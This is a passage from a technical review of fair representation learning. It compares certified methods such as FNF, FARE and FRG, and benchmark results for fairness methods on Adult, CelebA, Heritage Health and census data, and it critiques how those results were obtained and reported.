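The theorem of Cerrato and colleagues does not apply to FNF, even though its networks are invertible, because the encoder uses S to choose the flow, so records from different groups can get the same code. In the paper's example, group 0 lies around the points (−3, 3) and (3, 3), group 1 lies around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and Y = 1 when both coordinates have the same sign. Leaving group 0 unchanged and multiplying group 1 by −1 places the groups exactly on top of each other, and Y can still be predicted from the sign of the first coordinate. Adversarial training on the same data rarely hid the group across 100 random seeds.

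For categorical records, the best pairing is found by sorting the record types by how common they are in each group and giving types of the same rank the same code. Suppose three types have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0 and of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in group 1. The distance between the groups is 0.4 before pairing. After sorting, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in group 1, so the distance falls to 0.1. Because this can pair people with different values of Y, the method can also sort separately within each predicted class, which makes the result somewhat less fair.

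If p₀ and p₁ are exact, the guarantee is that the distance estimated from n samples per group is too low by more than ε with probability at most δ. By the paper's formula, an ε of 0.05 and a δ of 5 per cent require about 3,500 samples from each group. If p₀ and p₁ are only estimates, each within a total variation distance of ε/2 of the truth, the true distance between the codes can be up to ε larger than the calculated one.

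The second part is weaker because usually nobody can calculate how far the estimates are from the truth. In practice, FNF therefore certifies the estimated population. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could create a framework for estimating these distributions. They also checked the limits with trained adversaries. On Adult, FNF's limit on the adversary's accuracy was 61.1 per cent, and the trained adversary reached 59.6 per cent. Income predictions were 84.4 per cent accurate, about 1.5 points lower than with the three adversarial methods. FNF also needs S for every new person to choose which flow to apply.

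### Certificates from a finite number of codes

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) write in *FARE* that a practical certificate should hold with high probability for the trusted party's actual finite sample, assume nothing about the population or the later classifiers, and give a limit below 1 on real data. They argue that no earlier method for fair representations, including FNF, met all these conditions. FNF's density estimates have guarantees only if the population is smooth enough.

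FARE stands for Fairness with Restricted Encoders. Its encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into k cells by a series of questions about their records and gives everyone in a cell the same code. The tree chooses each question to minimise

(1 − γ) · Gini(Y) + γ · (0.5 − Gini(S)),

where Gini(Y) = 2p(1 − p) and p is the share of people in a cell with Y = 1. Gini(S) is the same quantity for S. The first term rewards cells in which most people have the same Y, and the second rewards cells with a balanced mix of groups. This is the coarse rounding that escapes the theorem of Cerrato and colleagues, and the encoder does not need S for new people.

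With finitely many codes, the best adversary simply guesses whichever group is over-represented in each cell. FARE limits this adversary's balanced accuracy in three steps, each with its own share of a total error probability of 5 per cent:

1. Use the training data to calculate a confidence interval for each group's share of the population.
2. Use separate validation data to calculate an upper limit on how unbalanced each cell is, with an error probability small enough for all k limits to hold at once.
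3. Use the test data to average these limits over the cells, and add a margin for sampling error.

If S* is the resulting limit on the balanced accuracy, the certificate is 2S* − 1. It holds with 95 per cent confidence for every classifier if the data are independent samples from the population where users will apply the codes.

The certificate depends strongly on the number of cells. Suppose the groups are equally large, and 10 cells contain 1,000 people each, split 55 to 45 in favour of one group or the other. The estimated largest possible parity gap is 0.10, but the certificate is about 0.19 after allowing for error in all 10 cells. With 100 cells of 100 people each and the same proportions, the certificate exceeds 0.4. A finer tree preserves more information about Y but loosens the certificate, while more data tightens it.

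On Heritage Health, with age as S, a classifier trained on one representation had 79.3 per cent accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points, and the certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds on the same representation, half for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible. All their gaps stayed below the bound, but some of the classifiers trained for accuracy were less fair than the original, so testing a single type of classifier would have underestimated the risk.

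The certificates were much looser in a transfer test with five new tasks. When the classifier's measured gap was limited to 0.20, the most accurate representations had certificates from 0.48 to 0.73. With a limit of 0.05, the certificates were 0.12 for three tasks but 0.43 and 0.57 for the other two. A high certificate may mean that a hostile user could do real harm, or only that the sample is too small to rule it out.

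### Choosing the limit in advance

FARE calculates the certificate after training, so a trusted party that wants a particular limit has to search for settings that achieve it. The method of Luo and colleagues, FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap ε and the acceptable failure probability δ first. It then works in three stages:

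1. It trains an encoder, by default a VAE, on most of the training data, with a penalty for failing a prediction of the final fairness test.
2. It trains a separate adversary to predict S from the finished codes.
3. It applies the adversary to data that neither network has seen and calculates a confidence interval for the adversary's parity gap. If the interval's upper limit is at most ε, it returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

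The adversary predicts S because the classifier with the largest parity gap is the one that best predicts S or its opposite. This holds for yes-or-no predictions, where the gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S). For rule A in the lending example, the covariance is −0.045 and the variance of S is 0.25, which gives a gap of 0.18. FRG does not try another encoder after one fails, because with repeated attempts an unfair encoder would eventually pass by chance.

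FRG guarantees that it returns an unfair encoder with probability at most δ, but "No Solution Found" counts as a success. If FRG returned "No Solution Found" in 90 per cent of trials and an unfair encoder in the other 10 per cent, it would satisfy a δ of 0.1 even though every encoder it returned was unfair. The guarantee is therefore informative only if FRG usually finds a solution, which it did in at least 90 per cent of trials on each dataset.

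The proof assumes independent samples, enough data for Student's t-test, and an optimal adversary. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because FRG uses a trained network instead. The confidence interval covers only that network's gap, and a stronger attack could produce a larger one, as happened to LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL. The risk increases when one group is small, because a network trained with the ordinary log loss may then guess the larger group for everyone, as in the single-bit example, which gives a parity gap of zero.

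Luo and colleagues tested FRG with δ = 0.1 on Adult, Heritage Health and Californian census data, using 20 randomly drawn training sets for each setting. FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90 per cent of trials, including when the task was to recover S. Methods without a certificate, including LAFTR, CFAIR and FCRL, often exceeded ε, especially when it was small. Twenty trials are a weak check on a 10 per cent limit, because a method with a true failure rate of 20 per cent would still fail at most twice in about one experiment in five.

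| | FNF | FARE | FRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit | Estimated distance plus a sampling margin | Certificate calculated after training | Value ε that the user chooses |
| Confidence | 1 − δ, chosen by the user | 95 per cent in the experiments | 1 − δ, chosen by the user |
| Main assumption | Accurate estimate of each group's distribution | Independent samples from the population | Independent samples, a large sample and an optimal adversary |
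| Needs S for new people | Yes | No | Yes |

FARE also stayed within the limit in Luo and colleagues' tests, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and its classifiers were usually less accurate than FRG's at small ε. Part of FRG's advantage comes from its stronger assumption, since it allows only for the best classifier it managed to train, while FARE allows for the worst possible classifier on its codes.

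## Results on the same datasets

Only a few methods have certificates. Most evidence comparing the families comes from papers that train several methods on the same data and measure the gaps in the resulting decisions.

### MMD-B-Fair against four earlier methods

Deka and Sutherland compared both versions of MMD-B-Fair with LAFTR, CFAIR, FCRL and sIPM on Adult, COMPAS and Heritage Health. They report scores, defined as one minus the gap, so a parity score of 84.5 per cent means a parity gap of 15.5 points. Every figure is an average over ten random seeds.

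They trained LAFTR, CFAIR and sIPM at the same seven fairness weights as their own method: 0, 0.1, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. No method ran at a weight between 0.1 and 1. Every method used the same encoder where possible, but LAFTR and CFAIR did badly with it on Adult, so for that dataset both used the smaller network from their original papers.

On COMPAS and Heritage Health, sIPM and both versions of MMD-B-Fair performed about equally well. On Adult, the equalized-odds version performed best, but this was on the unusual test set mentioned earlier, in which sex and income are unrelated. Deka and Sutherland report a chi-squared statistic for the two variables of 1,178 in the training data and 0.0 in the test data, where zero means they are exactly unrelated. Chance would hardly ever produce an exact zero, and each sex makes up half of this test set although two thirds of the people in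 Adult are men, so someone must have balanced it.

Balancing the dataset removes its main difficulty, because when base rates are equal, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds without making errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about performance on the usual Adult task.

### Five new tasks on Heritage Health

Deka and Sutherland also tested transfer. They trained each encoder to predict the Charlson index with age as S, then trained ordinary classifiers on the codes to predict five groups of medical conditions not used in training the encoders. The table converts their scores into gaps and averages them over the five tasks. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

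| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 66.4 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| CFAIR | 66.0 | 34.9 | 26.8 |
| FCRL | 60.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| sIPM | 71.5 | 28.7 | 25.7 |
| MMD-B-Fair, parity version | 69.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| MMD-B-Fair, equalized-odds version | 69.5 | 11.0 | 7.7 |

Deka and Sutherland conclude that the equalized-odds version of MMD-B-Fair was fairer than every competitor except FCRL and more accurate than every competitor except sIPM. This holds on average but not for every task. On METAB3, LAFTR reached 72.9 per cent accuracy and CFAIR 72.2, against 69.4 for MMD-B-Fair. The accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how common each condition is. If 30 per cent of patients had a condition, a classifier that predicted "no" for everyone would be 70 per cent accurate and perfectly fair.

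The equalized-odds version also had a smaller parity gap than the parity version on all five tasks. Age and the Charlson index are strongly related in this dataset, and the parity version handles such relationships badly. On METAB3 its gap was 34.4 points. A gap that large requires a total variation distance of at least 0.34 between the distributions of the two age groups' codes, yet a probe on the method's codes had predicted age no better than the majority rate. The probe and transfer experiments may have used different fairness weights, since Deka and Sutherland do not state the weight used for the transfer results.

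On all five tasks, LAFTR's parity score is 52.3 and CFAIR's is 65.1, although their accuracies and equalized-odds scores vary. Deka and Sutherland do not explain this. The codes may have collapsed into two clusters, so that almost any classifier would split people the same way on every task. That seems unlikely for LAFTR, because probes predicted age from its codes with 100 per cent accuracy, and two clusters that produce a parity gap of 47.7 points could not reveal everyone's age group. The other possibility is an error in calculating or copying the scores.

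LAFTR's results also differ from those of a very similar experiment in its own paper, where its average equalized-odds gap was 0.16, compared with 0.26 for a classifier using the raw records. Madras and colleagues add the two differences that Deka and Sutherland average, so the comparable figure from Deka and Sutherland's newer experiment is 0.85. The tasks were not identical, but different conditions alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

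### FairSplit's comparison on CelebA and Adult

In 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues compared FairSplit with seven other fairness methods. For each method, they searched a grid of settings, discarded those whose average precision on validation data fell below 95 per cent of ERM's, and kept the remaining setting with the smallest validation parity gap. The table gives the test results on CelebA, with "attractive" as Y and gender as S. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five seeds, and the equalized-odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

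| Method | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.8 ± 0.8 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Adversary on the output | 45.9 ± 3.4 | 57.1 | 84.9 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 37.1 ± 13.3 | 42.7 | 80.4 |
| Prejudice remover | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 13.5 | 80.6 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 11.6 | 81.3 |
| DiffMCDP | 20.4 ± 2.4 | 9.8 | 80.6 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 ± 1.1 | 5.2 | 80.4 |

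The prejudice remover penalises the mutual information between predictions and S. DiffMCDP penalises MCDP, the parity gap at the worst cut-off. FairMixup and DRAlign had parity gaps of 37.2 and 31.7 points.

The selection rule affects the results in this table because it favours methods that lose accuracy gradually over methods that work up to a point and then collapse, which have to stop early. FairSplit lost almost as much average precision as the rule allows, scoring 80.4 against a minimum of 80.3, which is 95 per cent of ERM's. The adversarial method lost none. Either stronger adversaries fell below the minimum, or they did not help, or the grid did not include them.

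FairSplit's lead over the HSIC penalty is about seven times its standard error, but its lead over DiffMCDP is less than twice its standard error, so five seeds aren't enough to distinguish FairSplit from DiffMCDP reliably. The result for MMD-B-Fair is the least certain. Its standard deviation over five seeds is 13.3, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for its average gap of about 21 to 54 points. That range includes the results for both the HSIC penalty and ERM.

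The results on Adult, with sex as S, look better for everyone:

| Method | Parity gap | Parity gap at the worst cut-off | Equalized-odds gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.4 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 76.7 |
| Adversary on the output | 6.1 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 3.7 | 15.0 | 26.8 | 73.1 |
| Prejudice remover | 3.6 | 19.1 | 26.9 | 74.5 |
| DiffMCDP | 3.0 | 11.0 | 28.4 | 73.6 |
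| HSIC on the predictions | 1.9 | 11.2 | 31.1 | 73.0 |
| FairSplit | 1.0 | 19.8 | 8.3 | 72.9 |

FairMixup and DRAlign reached parity gaps of 1.1 and 0.7 points, so three methods are practically tied on parity. FairSplit appears to stand out because it was the only method that also narrowed the equalized-odds gap.

That combination is suspicious, because base rates differ by 19.8 points and a useful classifier cannot come close to both criteria at once. The figures limit how useful FairSplit's classifier can be. Let π be the share of women with high incomes, 11.3 per cent. Writing out the two groups' approval rates and subtracting them gives

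base-rate gap × (men's TPR − men's FPR) ≤ parity gap + π · (gap in TPR) + (1 − π) · (gap in FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. FairSplit's gap in true positive rates was 8.2 points, which leaves about 0.1 for false positive rates. The right side is therefore 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.0 points. Dividing by the base-rate gap shows that the classifier approved high-earning men at most about 10 percentage points more often than other men. For ERM the same algebra gives a difference of at least 53 points.

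The average precision shows that FairSplit's scores still rank people well. The likely explanation is that hardly anyone's score exceeds the cut-off of 0.5, and Shkabrii and colleagues note that predicted scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below it. A classifier that predicts a high income for nobody has no gap of any kind. A user who lowered the cut-off to find more high earners could face a parity gap of up to 19.8 points, more than with the HSIC penalty or DiffMCDP. On CelebA the same calculation gives a difference of roughly 40 to 50 points, so FairSplit's classifier is useful there.

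On UTKFace, FairSplit had the second-smallest parity gap of the three fairness methods that can handle more than two groups.

### Frozen image models

Shkabrii and colleagues also ran their transfer test on frozen CLIP features, from high cheekbones to youth, with two more image models: a second version of CLIP and DINOv2, a model from Meta that learned from images without captions. Each cell gives the result without and with FairSplit:

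| Frozen model | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 21.4 → 9.1 | 23.6 → 4.8 | 96.5 → 93.1 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 23.4 → 12.2 | 29.4 → 8.5 | 96.6 → 93.6 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 23.5 → 9.1 | 35.3 → 7.1 | 95.2 → 90.9 |

They chose the settings on the first model and reused them on the other two, so the gains do not depend on tuning for each model. But ERM is the only baseline in this test, so the test cannot show whether an adversary or a simpler kernel penalty on the same frozen features would have done as well.

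The choice of image network matters as much as the choice of method. In another experiment, Shkabrii and colleagues kept FairSplit's settings but varied the smaller network that they train for CelebA. The parity gap ranged from 18.3 points with ResNet-18 to 31.2 with EfficientNetV2-S, a spread as wide as the difference between FairSplit and DRAlign in the main comparison. With MobileNetV4-S the gap was 19.3, but average precision dropped from 84.0 to 74.7, so the 95 per cent rule would have excluded this result.

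### Benchmarks without a method of their own

*FFB* (2023), the Fair Fairness Benchmark, is open-source code for comparing methods that build fairness into training. It includes standard data preparation and reference implementations of the methods, and it measures predictive performance by accuracy, average precision and AUC, because accuracy alone is a poor measure when the recorded labels are biased.

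Shkabrii and colleagues followed its short protocol of 150 training steps. On CelebA each step uses 128 images, so training covers about 19,000 of the dataset's 200,000 images. They added a warm-up in which every fairness method trains for accuracy alone during the first 50 steps, leaving only 100 steps with the fairness loss. That may be enough for a kernel penalty, which is usable from the first batch, but it is very little time for an adversary, which has to learn its task before it can improve the encoder.

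*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark for medical images, tested eleven algorithms on ten datasets with three criteria for choosing the final model. None of the fairness algorithms was significantly fairer than ERM, whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data or from a different one. The criterion for choosing the model, however, made a large difference.

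A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one training method produces three candidate models, and the two groups are the same size:

| Candidate | AUC, group 0 | AUC, group 1 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

A developer who wants the best average accuracy picks A. One who wants the best result for the worse-off group picks B. A rule like that of Shkabrii and colleagues, which takes the smallest gap among models with at least 95 per cent of the best average, selects C, even though C is less accurate than B for both groups. The same method can therefore appear unfair, fair or wasteful. If one paper selects by average accuracy and another by the gap, their tables are not comparable, even if they use the same data and code.

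A later benchmark, *FairMedFM* (2024), switches to large pretrained models. It covers 20 of them and 17 medical datasets, but only six fairness algorithms, three of which are for classification.

### One representation, three classifiers

All the comparisons above judge a method mostly by one kind of classifier. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, from August 2026, varies the classifier.

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a huge number of tables. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without further training. The paper's model, FairTFM, was trained on 300,000 synthetic tables. For each table, the training procedure picked a random column to serve as S, removed it from the records, and used an adversary with gradient reversal to hide it. FairTFM needs S for the labelled people in a new table but not for the people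 whose labels it predicts.

FairTFM's developers tested it as an encoder on census data from Alabama, with an income above $50,000 as Y and sex, race or age as S. They compared four inputs: the raw records, FairTFM's codes, the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, and the output of Correlation Remover, which subtracts from every column whatever a linear formula can predict from S. On each input they trained a logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost. They averaged the results over three seeds.

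With XGBoost, FairTFM's codes gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the prototypes did. Correlation Remover did best with logistic regression, and an evaluation with that classifier alone would have made it look like a sound choice, but it made XGBoost's predictions much less fair. It would leave the toy representation from the first section unchanged, for example, so a decision tree with cuts at −0.5 and 0.5 would still separate the groups perfectly.

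Probes gave similar results. An XGBoost probe predicted S with an AUC of 0.78 from the raw records, 0.75 from the codes of a model trained without an adversary, and 0.54 from the codes of the same kind of model trained with the largest adversary weight. At a much smaller weight, the AUC for predicting income fell from 0.83 to 0.81. The paper defines a fair representation as one that is independent of S within each value of Y, but its adversary never receives Y, so training pushes towards independence from S overall.

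FairTFM's own predictions, averaged over 120 census tasks, show the usual price of fairness:

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness term | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.134 |
| FairTFM, light adversary | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, heavy adversary | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.043 | 0.078 |

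FairPFN is an earlier foundation model whose training aims at a causal definition of fairness. It had the smallest parity gap, but its AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.731 for FairTFM with the heavy adversary. In Alabama, with age as S, classical models trained under explicit fairness constraints reached better combinations of accuracy and equalized odds than FairTFM.

### Why the rankings change

Some methods appear in several papers, on what is nominally the same task, and their order is not stable. Liu and colleagues found that the prejudice remover had a smaller parity gap on Adult than an HSIC penalty on the predictions, 0.7 points against 2.7. Shkabrii and colleagues found the reverse, 3.6 against 1.9. Even within the paper by Liu and colleagues the order depends on the data:

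| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Parity gap, MMD on the hidden layer | Parity gap, HSIC on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Adult, race | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| COMPAS, sex | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS, race | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Part of this comes from the choice of operating point. For race on Adult, accuracy was 85.0 per cent with the HSIC penalty and 83.1 per cent with the MMD, so the HSIC penalty may have been given less weight. With only one result per method, one cannot tell a weak method from a lightly weighted one, so a curve over many weights is more informative.

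Shi, Kong and Jiang (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, provide a starker conflict. They fine-tune an encoder to lower the distance covariance between its codes and S within each value of Y, and they compare this with eight alternatives over 20 repetitions. Four of their fairness baselines also appear in the comparison by Shkabrii and colleagues. The table gives the parity gap at the worst cut-off on Adult, in points:

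| Method | Shi and colleagues | Shkabrii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Adversary on the output | 29.3 | 16.7 |
| FairMixup | 24.9 | 17.2 |
| DRAlign | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| DiffMCDP | 11.5 | 11.0 |

Three of the four methods made the gap much worse in Shi and colleagues' paper, while all four cut it by nearly half or more in Liu and colleagues'. Much of this difference comes from the networks trained without a fairness term. Shi and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.7 per cent for theirs, close to the 75.2 per cent from predicting a low income for everyone, while Liu and colleagues reached 85.6 per cent. A network that has barely learned to separate high from low earners probably gives most people similar scores, so it starts with a small gap that other methods can easily exceed.

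Their results on bank marketing data also raise doubts about how well they tuned the baselines. The ordinary network was 90.7 per cent accurate and their own method 90.6, but the four other fairness methods in the table reached only 59 to 61 per cent. These methods usually lose far less than 30 points of accuracy.

This is a general hazard, because researchers know their own method best and have the strongest reason to tune it. In the papers by Deka and Sutherland, Shkabrii and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues, the new method ranks at or near the top. MMD-B-Fair led on Adult in its own paper but finished in the lower half of the parity ranking on both datasets when Shkabrii and colleagues ran it. They had to adapt its code to the FFB setup, and they chose weights of 0.2 and 0.5, which lie in the range that Deka and Sutherland's grid skips. Both papers could be right,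 since they use different test sets, batch sizes and networks, and one plots curves while the other picks a point. But a ranking that changes this much when someone else runs the code is weak evidence about the method. The most sceptical result, that fairness algorithms do not significantly beat ERM, comes from Zong and colleagues, who were running a benchmark and had no new algorithm to defend.

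### Which families meet in which comparison

The larger gap in the evidence is that most papers leave out at least one family altogether:

| Comparison | Disentangling | Adversarial | Kernel or related distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deka and Sutherland | None | LAFTR, CFAIR | MMD-B-Fair, sIPM |
| Shkabrii and colleagues | None | Adversary on the output | FairSplit, MMD-B-Fair, HSIC on the predictions |
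| Liu and colleagues | None | None | MMD, HSIC |
| *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* | None | FairTFM | None |
| Ma and colleagues | CAD-VAE and six earlier methods | None | None |

Deka and Sutherland write that their method does well against earlier work based on generative modelling, but none of the four methods they compare against isolates S in a generative model's latent code. Shkabrii and colleagues leave such methods out because they regard them as meant for generating fair or counterfactual data, not for classification, although FFVAE was designed for classifiers that its users train later. In the one adversarial method they include, the adversary acts on the prediction, so their table has no encoder trained against an adversary, which is the kind of encoder a trusted party would release. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Liu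 and colleagues, likewise has only penalties as baselines.

*FairContrast* (2025) is one of the few papers that compare an adversarial method, Adversarial Forgetting, with a variational one, CVIB, on the same datasets: Adult, Heritage Health and German Credit. It reports that both reached smaller parity gaps than other methods but lost a lot of accuracy. The figures depend on the setting, though. In its table for Heritage Health, Adversarial Forgetting is accurate (81.7 per cent) but unfair, with a parity gap of 57 points.

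The audit by Cerrato and colleagues tested all three families under one protocol. The methods' decisions were about equally fair, but the methods differed in how much of S a probe could recover, which most of the tables above do not report.
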